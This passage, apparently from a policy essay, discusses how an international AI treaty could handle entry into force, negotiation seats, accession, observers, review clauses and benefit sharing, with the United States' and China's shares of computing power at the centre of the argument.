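An AI treaty would face a harder version of the same choice. If it needs both the United States and China in order to start, either can block it, but if it starts without them, its members might limit themselves while the leading developers carry on. A threshold based on computing power would not avoid the problem. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, so a treaty that required ratification by states with more than 25 per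 cent of the total would need the United States, and one that required more than 85 per cent would need China too.

Drafters could let the rules on incident reports, shared tests and inspections take effect after perhaps ten ratifications, but delay the cap on training until the United States and China ratify. They could also let willing states waive the conditions for the treaty to take effect and be bound early. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America allowed this, and it took effect among some states about 25 years before Argentina and Brazil were fully bound.

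### What else drafters can change

A seat in the negotiations is worth most to a state that has leverage but no established position, such as South Korea. The state should get its seat before a text exists, since a government that arrives later can do little except object. India had a seat in Geneva and still refused, so a seat does not help much if the others will never accept the state's main demand. Reluctant states may also use their seats to weaken the treaty, as American negotiators did with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

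Open accession would let any state join on the same terms from the first day. Those terms should not depend on which states were ahead when the treaty opened. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has classed India as a non-nuclear-weapon state since 1968 because of its cut-off date, and permanent seats for the United States and China on an AI council could similarly hold other states in a lower rank. Drafters could instead tie duties and seats to a state's current computing power and recalculate them every few years.

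A state that refuses to join can still follow the talks and defend its interests as an observer. American observers attended the 2010 conference that largely exempted citizens of outside states from the International Criminal Court's power over the crime of aggression. That concession did not prevent later American sanctions against court officials. Observers are probably most useful for technical work on testing and incidents, to which the United States and China might send experts even if they rejected the cap.

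A review clause gives outsiders a date by which they might change the terms, but it can also give them a reason to wait. Finke warns that if companies expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse, they may spend its term preparing to expand. Finke adds that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty under the Vienna Convention. The parties would probably disagree about whether this had happened, so the treaty should specify what level of outside activity triggers a review. It could also provide for a review whenever a state with a large share of the world's computing power joins.

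Benefit sharing would do little to attract the United States, but it could determine what India or a small host state does. Treaties already use it. Wasil and colleagues note that the organisations that oversee the chemical weapons ban and nuclear inspections help their members with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which could make access to chips conditional on inspections.

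The form of the benefit also matters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that a general-purpose system is hard to share widely because people can also misuse it. Access over the internet lets the owner watch for misuse, but the owner can also switch it off after an election. Chips on a country's own soil are harder to take away but easier to use for forbidden training. A cautious offer might combine supervised chips with a long supply contract and require the parties to keep delivering for a year or two after any dispute begins, unless inspectors find a violation.
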